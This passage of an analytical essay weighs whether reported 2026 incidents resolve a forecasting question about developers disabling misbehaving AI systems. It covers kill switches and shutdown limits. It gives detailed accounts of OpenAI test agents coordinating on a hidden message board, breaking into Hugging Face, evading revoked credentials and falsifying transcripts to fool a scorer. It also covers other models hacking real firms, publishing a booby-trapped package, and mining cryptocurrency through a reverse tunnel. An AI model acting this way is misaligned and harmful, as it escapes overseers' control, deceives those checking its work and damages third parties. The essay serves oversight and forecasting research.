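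Developers of open models could never pass the response test if it required success. FRI's criteria count attempts, so a developer that closes its own service and tries to get public copies removed should pass. A developer that leaves the download page up hasn't tried to disable the model, even if it closes its service.

### Kill switches and their limits

No single switch can turn off AI, as Axios explains in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A powerful system runs on many machines at once, so companies are building layers of controls that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need.

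The "kill switches" now on sale mostly act on agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that blocks an agent's credentials and can halt a single request, a session, the agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The security company CrowdStrike has launched a tool that ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. These products are for organisations that use agents and leave the developer's weights untouched, so using one doesn't disable a model on the strict reading.

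A person or monitoring program also has to notice the problem first. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Axios reports that when Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks, it missed the same half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel actions it has already started. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut agents' connections to the machines that run their models, as well as end the agents' processes.

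The difficulties grow once a system has copied itself. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six steps for stopping an AI system in the United States. The developer is involved in the first three:

1. monitor the system
2. disconnect it and revoke its credentials
3. shut down the model
4. switch off the data centre
5. force network companies to cut the data centre's connections
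6. cut its electricity

The third step fails if copies are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control. The later steps then depend on other people. A data centre's operator may refuse to help or be impossible to reach, and a single missed network connection could keep the system online. Cutting the power may not work either, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could run in many more places, most of them smaller and harder to spot.

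Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines. It is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He looks at three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

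- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and buildings would shield many of the computers inside. Other countries might take it for a nuclear attack and retaliate.
- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread, but the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and would have to coordinate without the internet.
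- **Specialised AI tools.** Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power and others would hunt it down and delete it. They are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer doubts that any of these would work reliably, which makes prevention much more important. In four RAND exercise sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior American officials facing AI agents that had spread through the world's computers. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out. They formed these opinions in a two-hour game, but the opinions are consistent with the technical problems that Vermeer describes.

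A developer may also be reluctant to act while it still can. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are slow to switch off products that earn them money. It says companies explained away each incident in which they saw a model planning to steal its own weights, for instance by attributing it to an artificial test. The page also argues that an AI smarter than humans would hide its plans until it had escaped, but that argument concerns systems much more capable than the FRI question requires.

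ZA50 doesn't resolve as yes if a utility cuts power to a data centre because the developer can't or won't act. This would be more alarming than most of the cases that do count, but ZA50 is about how developers respond, and refusing to act is a very different response from shutting down a model. A separate question should cover such cases. A developer that asks a cloud company to switch off its model does count as having acted.

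### Failed attempts

FRI is right to count failed attempts. An attempt would most likely fail because the system had put itself out of the developer's reach, so a question that required success would resolve "no" for some of the most serious incidents. Partial success should count too, because a developer that stops 9,990 copies of a model but can't find the last ten has clearly tried to disable the model.

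A shutdown attempt counts only if someone with the authority to shut the model down orders it and people or automated controls start carrying out the order. A board that discusses a shutdown and decides against it hasn't attempted one. Neither has a company whose engineer switches off a model on her own initiative and whose manager restarts it an hour later.

### The $5 million floor

McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to estimates of the computing cost of final training runs as a guide to what a system cost "to develop". These estimates work for a model trained from scratch, but developers often build new models by training old ones further.

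Whether a model meets the spending floor depends on which spending counts. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a model and then $2 million on extra training to improve it. If only the extra training counts, the improved model falls below the floor. But if all past spending counts, a student could download a model that cost someone else $50 million, adapt it for $300, and have a version that meets the floor. The student could then resolve the FRI question by deleting their copy.

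The best rule is to count what the developer itself spent on the model and on any earlier models whose weights went into it. The company's new version then counts as a $202 million system and the student's as a $300 system. This rule also fits FRI's requirement that the system be the developer's "own creation".

The rule could exclude a dangerous system. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and loses control of it. Shutting the system down wouldn't count if the firm spent less than $5 million of its own on training. But if the rule also counted the original developer's training costs, it would cover any hobbyist's downloaded model.

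The floor will also become less meaningful with time. Another FRI question (OX40) is about whether the computing needed for a given level of performance will fall by more than half each year between 2035 and 2040. If the cost only halved each year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years. Including salaries, data and failed experiments would offset some of this drop, and is closer to what "develop" normally means. Inflation would make the floor easier to reach, because ZA50 doesn't specify which year's dollars it uses. Fixing the sum in 2022 dollars, as FRI does in its question on deception, solves that problem.

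### Showing that the behaviour caused the response

The behaviour was a real reason for the response if the developer would not otherwise have stopped the model when it did. Suppose a developer plans to retire a model in June, but in March the model secretly copies itself to another company's server, and the developer switches it off that week. The behaviour counts as a real reason because it brought the shutdown forward by three months. It would not count if the developer had waited until June as planned.

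Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show why the order of events is weak evidence that misbehaviour caused a developer's response. In those scenarios, the plan to replace the model provoked the misbehaviour. If this happened outside a test and the developer went ahead with the planned replacement, the misbehaviour would come before the replacement without causing it.

Plans made before the incident are the best public evidence of why a developer shut down a system, because a retirement date already sent to customers shows that the developer intended to retire it anyway. If a company has three models of about the same age and running cost, and switches off only the one that misbehaved, the behaviour is the likely reason. The company's own explanation is less reliable, because the company may blame costs for a shutdown it ordered out of fear, or present a commercial decision as caution. Internal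 messages from the time would usually show the real reason, but outsiders rarely see them.

The behaviour can also cause a shutdown indirectly, as when a model hacks a hospital and the public outcry leads a regulator to order the model offline. But the event counts only if the developer stops the model that misbehaved. Cancelling the release of that model's successor would not count, because the successor has done nothing on the list.

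### A better response clause

The response clause could then read as follows.

*Because of the behaviour, the developer stopped all use of the model that showed it, or seriously attempted to. The following rules apply.*

- *"All use" includes use by customers, by the developer's own staff and in training. It excludes isolated work to study or repair the model. The developer may keep the weights.*
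- *The stop lasted at least 30 days. If the developer put a corrected version into use sooner, this was a repair and does not count.*
- *A failed or partial stop counts if someone with authority ordered it, the developer began to carry it out, and it intended the stop to last at least 30 days.*
- *If others hold copies of the weights, the developer must also have tried to get those copies removed or switched off.*
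- *The developer acted by choice, under an order from a regulator, or by asking another organisation to act for it.*
- *Without the behaviour, the developer would not have stopped the model when it did.*
- *The developer itself had spent at least $5 million in 2022 dollars on developing the model, including any earlier models whose weights went into it.*
- *A panel with access to the developer's internal records decides disputed cases.*

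Under this clause, stopping an agent, revoking its credentials or cancelling a release is never enough by itself. Halting a training run counts only if the unfinished model also goes out of use for 30 days. The 30-day rule will produce some awkward results. For example, the answer would be no if a developer shut its best model down completely and brought it back after three weeks. FRI's wording sets no minimum duration, so the answer to the original question would still be yes in that case if the behaviour was the reason for the shutdown.

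## The attack on Hugging Face and what OpenAI shut down

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were supposed to stay inside the test. Within two weeks OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind most of the attack and locked up its weights. This case is the strongest candidate for a yes on the FRI question, and it meets both tests even on the strict reading of "disable".

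Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August 2026. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second report. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Their report is only partly independent, because OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove anything that wasn't already public. They say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

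### The task

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Under the instructions, the agent could use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used another method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

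Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves were from that group.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

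### The attack

OpenAI let the agents install software through an internal service, and the agents found they could also use it to leave each other messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent's reaction on finding the board was "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left in public, and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get into its servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of its computers, and downloaded four private collections of source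 code. They also took over a machine that somebody else had rented from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. They hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents divided up the work, with some searching for credentials and others coordinating. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Agents with little of their computing budget left sometimes agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the task but could teach the others something.

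At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Neither event counts towards the response test. OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the attack, so it can't have stopped the agents in response to it, and Hugging Face was the victim, not the developer.

Agents next targeted OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. Some of these agents ran on a third model, also internal, from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release.

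### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages and probing the internal network, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the software service. Staff discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator rights over it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.

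The rebuild erased the message board, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

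Hugging Face went public first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its internal software service. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its newer monitoring, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have triggered an alert more than a day before the breach.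 This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built this monitoring with hindsight.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began with the test and only later moved on to the model. Its main steps were these:

- **20 July.** It stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the test from starting again. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.
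- **By 23 July.** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models, and had locked down the weights.
- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and all use of the research model, and of other models derived from it.
- **29 July.** It found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been receiving a small amount of traffic.

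OpenAI kept the weights. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. It told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### Whether the behaviour was power-seeking

Hacking is on FRI's list, and the agents hacked a real company. OpenAI had asked each agent to hack one program in one particular way, but the agents chose to attack Hugging Face themselves. They also recognised that they had gone beyond the task. METR searched a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The attack was therefore unauthorised as well as autonomous, and it meets the redrafted behaviour clause as easily as FRI's original.

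The agents also evaded OpenAI's attempts to curtail them. OpenAI revoked their credentials and closed the route they had used, but agents found another within two days of the rebuild. Most of the agents on the second board were new, because OpenAI had started new runs, but they ran on the same models. If "system" means the model, the same system that OpenAI tried to restrict on 5 July escaped the restriction on 8 July.

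The case for the other items is weaker. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but worried that this would be social engineering (using deceit to get information or access from people) and asked the other agents first. METR treats this as an example of ethical limits holding. Another agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description, which might count as an attempt to manipulate whoever reviewed it. The agents used a good deal of other people's computing power, but we can't say whether the amount was "large" without a price for it. Hugging Face's cluster is infrastructure in the programmer's sense, but FRI lists infrastructure alongside manufacturing plants, which suggests something more like a power station.

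Some agents were following orders, but those orders came from other agents with no person behind them, and an order from one copy of a model to another doesn't make the model less autonomous. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised harm, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

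### Why the agents wanted to understand the scorer

OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July. It also reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, believed the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. METR differs slightly and thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

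Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal one. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. An agent with an impossible task could not pass that check honestly, so the agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They hoped to learn how it worked from private data on Hugging Face.

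OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check. Any agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score.

METR had an AI system label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
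| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the labelling system chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These percentages aren't very reliable, because METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and says the two reasons were often hard to separate. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, a model that had taken part in the attack and tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. The general finding is more convincing, because the agents already had the flags and kept going. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog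 post OpenAI published with the technical report, also says that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue the attack days after they had found the correct flag.

None of this changes the answer to the behaviour test, which has no condition about motive, but it helps show that the power-seeking was instrumental. The agents had no evident goal beyond a test score, and they took credentials and control of machines because these looked useful for getting it, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The clearest examples are the 66 agents interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and pursued access that might be useful to the whole group.

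On the other hand, the agents did not try very hard to survive. Several agreed to protect the group's chance of beating the test through experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One of them had a very large budget left but reasoned that its sacrifice was rational because it had little chance of passing anyway.

Some agents showed a little of the restraint Thorstad has in mind when he says he wouldn't rob a bank. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using the stolen credentials. But of 533 agents on the board before the attack began, over 90% joined in. For these two models, at least, recognising that an act was wrong did little to prevent it.

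The agents' interest in hiding things also shows that this was not all a malfunction. At least 20% of those METR studied were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them, replacing a command they had run with a different one. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but a falsified transcript misleads a human investigator just as well.

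### Whether OpenAI disabled the system

OpenAI's actions on 25 July meet the strict reading. Nobody outside the company had ever used the research model, so OpenAI stopped all use of it by ending training and internal use. The loose reading requires less, so the actions meet it too. Both answers depend on the word "disable" in the question. If the only word were "destroy", the answer would be no, because OpenAI still has the weights and has described conditions under which it could use models again.

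OpenAI clearly shut the prototype down because of its behaviour. Research prototypes don't last long, and OpenAI might well have dropped this one by the end of the year anyway. But within a week of discovering the break-in, it encrypted the prototype, searched for stray copies and stopped work on everything derived from it, which a company wouldn't do if it had simply finished with a prototype.

The research model probably also meets the cost threshold. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a leading company's model of that size almost certainly cost far more than $5 million to develop.

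My proposed wording in the last section would be harder to satisfy because it requires 30 days out of use. Thirty days from 25 July is 24 August, and two days later both reports described the model as locked away. The case is slightly less clear because OpenAI shut down a stray version on 29 July, and 30 days from then is 28 August, after the reports appeared. But my wording also accepts a partial stop if the developer meant it to last, and changing the encryption keys is a strong sign that OpenAI did.

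Almost all the evidence for the shutdown comes from OpenAI, which is the weakest part of the case. METR couldn't run the research model, which is consistent with what OpenAI told it, but METR's remit didn't include checking the company's clean-up. OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing to have dealt with the problem, but its account includes details that a company inventing a shutdown would probably leave out, such as the version it missed until 29 July. I would put the chance that OpenAI didn't take the model out of use at no more than a few per cent.

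### The model that stayed on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol meets the behaviour test but not the response test. Its agents ran commands on a Hugging Face machine and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI stopped the test runs in which this happened but kept selling the model, which METR used to investigate the attack.

In its defence, OpenAI says customers don't get Sol in the form that misbehaved. The test versions ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI adds to its products. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the settings used in ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. These results are early and come from OpenAI's own test, but they are a sensible reason for it to treat the two models differently.

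Whether Sol counts as a disabled system for the FRI question depends on whether "system" means a running agent or the model, because OpenAI disabled every Sol agent in the test but not the model itself. This ambiguity doesn't affect the research model, since OpenAI stopped both its agents and the model.

### OpenAI's other responses that summer

The table applies the same two readings to OpenAI's other responses in July and August 2026. A "yes" means the response, together with the behaviour before it, would satisfy the FRI question.

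| Response | Strict | Loose | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July: takes the software service offline, revokes credentials and pauses some tests | No | Yes | "System" |
| By 20 July: pauses internal access to a long-running model, then restores some of it | No | Yes, if one of its failures is on FRI's list | "Disable" |
| After 20 July: pauses research use of leading models with certain tools | No | Yes, for the models in the attack | "System" |
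| Announced 18 August: pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | No | No, unless a whole model family is one system | "System" |
| Announced 18 August: keeps its largest planned training run on hold | No | No | "Displays" |
| August: pauses some work on Astra | No | No | "Displays" |

In early July, after agents had hacked an internal service and got round the limits on their internet access, OpenAI cut off their credentials and paused a number of tests. If stopping some of a model's agents is enough, this response satisfied the FRI question on about 5 July, before anyone had touched Hugging Face's servers that month. But this was when OpenAI understood the problem least, and it restarted the tests two days later. It would be strange to record the event as happening then, which is a good reason to prefer the strict reading.

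The long-running model is harder to judge. OpenAI described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack. A small number of staff had been using the model for long tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

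"Novel failures" is vague. It could refer to the model getting round a restriction that OpenAI had placed on it, which is on FRI's list, or only to it damaging somebody's files, which isn't. In either case OpenAI repaired the model and brought it back, so the incident could count as a yes only on the loose reading.

OpenAI's pause on tools covered more models than its action against the research model, but restricted them less. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that straight after the incident it stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. Customers kept their access throughout, so the pause didn't disable any model they were using.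 It also covered models that had done nothing wrong, so for those models it wasn't a response to their behaviour.

The same document announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. News coverage made the pause the best-known of OpenAI's responses, but it's one of the weakest candidates, because pausing work on a different system from the one that misbehaved doesn't qualify. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, but the main attacker was a model OpenAI never intended to release.

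The only argument for a yes depends on counting a whole model family as one system. The third model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, belonged to the same family as Astra, so pausing Astra's training would then be a response to something the system had done. But OpenAI says that the two were distinct models with different later training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Counting them as one system would also be absurd, because a company could then never disable a system without abandoning every model related to it.

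OpenAI attributed the pause both to the attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work all continued.

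The last two rows fail more simply, because FRI's question is about how a system has behaved. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold on 18 August, but it hasn't produced a system whose behaviour could be judged. The pauses in work on Astra were a sensible precaution, but they followed from what OpenAI thought the model might be able to do, not from anything it had done. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI required the strictest security for work on it, and a significant number of tasks had to wait until they met the new standard.

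### Whether the forecasting sites have counted it

Manifold and Metaculus are the most likely places to find a formal answer. Manifold's question was open at 66% in May 2025, and Metaculus's was open at 70% in October 2024. Both figures predate the attack by more than a year, so they don't reflect it.

The attack meets Manifold's extra condition about credible sources, since OpenAI has reported the shutdown in detail. It also fits the causal title that both sites use.

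The question should resolve as yes under FRI's criteria as written, with 25 July 2026 as the date. Two arguments for no remain. The first is that an unreleased prototype isn't really an "AI system", but the criteria don't require release, and the prototype almost certainly meets the minimum cost. The second is that OpenAI only quarantined the model and could bring it back, but the criteria don't require a permanent shutdown, and a later restart wouldn't undo the attempt.

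## Other incidents and tests judged by the same criteria

Models from developers other than OpenAI have also hacked real companies or taken resources nobody had given them. But in the other well-documented cases, no developer is known to have taken a model out of use because of what it did. Developers mostly stopped the test, fixed the model's environment or trained the model further. The closest case to a full shutdown was the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which had a different cause.

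### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an agent for programming and other multi-step computer work, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, also describes what the agent did during training.

The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do huge numbers of calculations to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, so the team checked its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

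The agent diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In one episode it also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which a computer elsewhere can send commands. A firewall that blocks incoming connections won't stop such a tunnel. Nobody had asked the agent to do either of these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

ROME is the clearest real example of FRI's item on computing power, but the team doesn't give the amount, so nobody can check whether it was "large". Mining software normally needs a wallet address to pay into, but the team's account doesn't mention a wallet, so it's unclear whether the agent opened one. The tunnel could also count as a step towards getting round the developers' control.

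The agent's purpose is harder to establish. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use, but it's not obvious what goal the mining served, since coins would not have helped the agent finish its tasks. The redrafted behaviour clause requires an act to serve something the system was doing, so ROME's mining might not meet it. However, mining takes several deliberate steps, which makes a simple malfunction unlikely. The mining meets FRI's own wording whatever its purpose.

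The team responded with more training. It collected and generated tasks containing hidden security traps, such as a code-editing job in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. It then produced examples of an agent handling these tasks safely, for use in later training. This was a repair, and the team went on to complete the model, so ROME fails the response test.

It might also have missed the $5 million floor. *Let It Flow* describes two stages of continued training on a total of about 800 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a model that used 30 billion parameters at a time would need about 1.4 × 10²³ calculations. A processor doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take 100,000 hours, which would cost $200,000 at $2 an hour. Salaries, data and reinforcement learning would add to that,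 as would the cost of the base model if Alibaba had built it. Even so, an agent that opens tunnels and mines cryptocurrency can evidently be fairly cheap to make.

### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular builds hacking tests for AI developers. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked real targets. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden data.

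Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results of a search of 141,006 test runs. The company later discovered a fourth incident that the search had missed. In each case the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
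- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
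- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 machines when it couldn't reach its target, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

All four models hacked, so they pass FRI's behaviour test. They also pass the redraft, because Anthropic hadn't asked them to attack a real organisation, although it had told them to break into something and hadn't said which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 is the most arguable case, because it attacked a company whose name matched the one it had been given, but Anthropic still hadn't knowingly permitted that attack.

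Mythos 5 also came close to meeting the item on bank accounts and wallets. It needed an email address to publish on PyPI, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, then gave up and found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. The failed attempts to get money don't count under FRI's wording, but they would under the redraft if they had a real chance of success.

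#### Whether the models knew

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated what they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026.

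In a later assessment, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single outputs from the run without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

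Researchers used the same method on the research model and Opus 4.7. The research model usually continued the attack when they restarted it near the point where it had stopped, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when they added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which makes its behaviour look slightly better.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. This explanation seems right, and it weakens the best argument for dismissing the incidents as mistakes. It doesn't change the verdict on the behaviour test, which concerns what the models did to real machines. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. This matters because nearly all the present evidence comes from Anthropic.

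#### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes two longer pauses. The company paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. By the end of August the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting review.

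Neither pause took a model out of use. Two of the models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were already finished, so pausing the training of unreleased models hardly affected them. On the loose reading, the halt on 23 July would count if any of the four models were being tested that day. On the strict reading, it clearly would not count, because at the end of August Anthropic was still writing rules for partners who used Mythos 5 and was selling the same underlying model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

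Those safeguards are Anthropic's main defence. The models in the incidents ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, and the company later found that Fable 5's filters would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. This is a good reason not to withdraw Fable 5, but a weaker defence of giving partners Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

In an earlier episode in February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and resumed from an older copy. The model had been writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Discarding the training looks more like destruction, but gaming a reward isn't on FRI's list, and going back three days to train a model differently is a repair.

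The time it took to notice the break-ins also made a shutdown less likely. The January incident went undetected until August, and the April incidents went undetected until July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own case. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. A developer can't disable a model over an incident it hasn't noticed, and after seven months it may already have replaced the model.

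#### Meta and Google

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems, according to *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann). On 6 August, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed the break-in and promised a full account once it had the facts. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. It announced an investigation but did not announce that it would withdraw the model.

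Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that it guessed passwords to enter one and used credentials found in public code collections to enter the other two. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google disclosed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified the target as real. It compared them to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The comparison is poor because companies that offer bounties invite people to look for flaws, whereas Gemini's targets were chosen by mistake.

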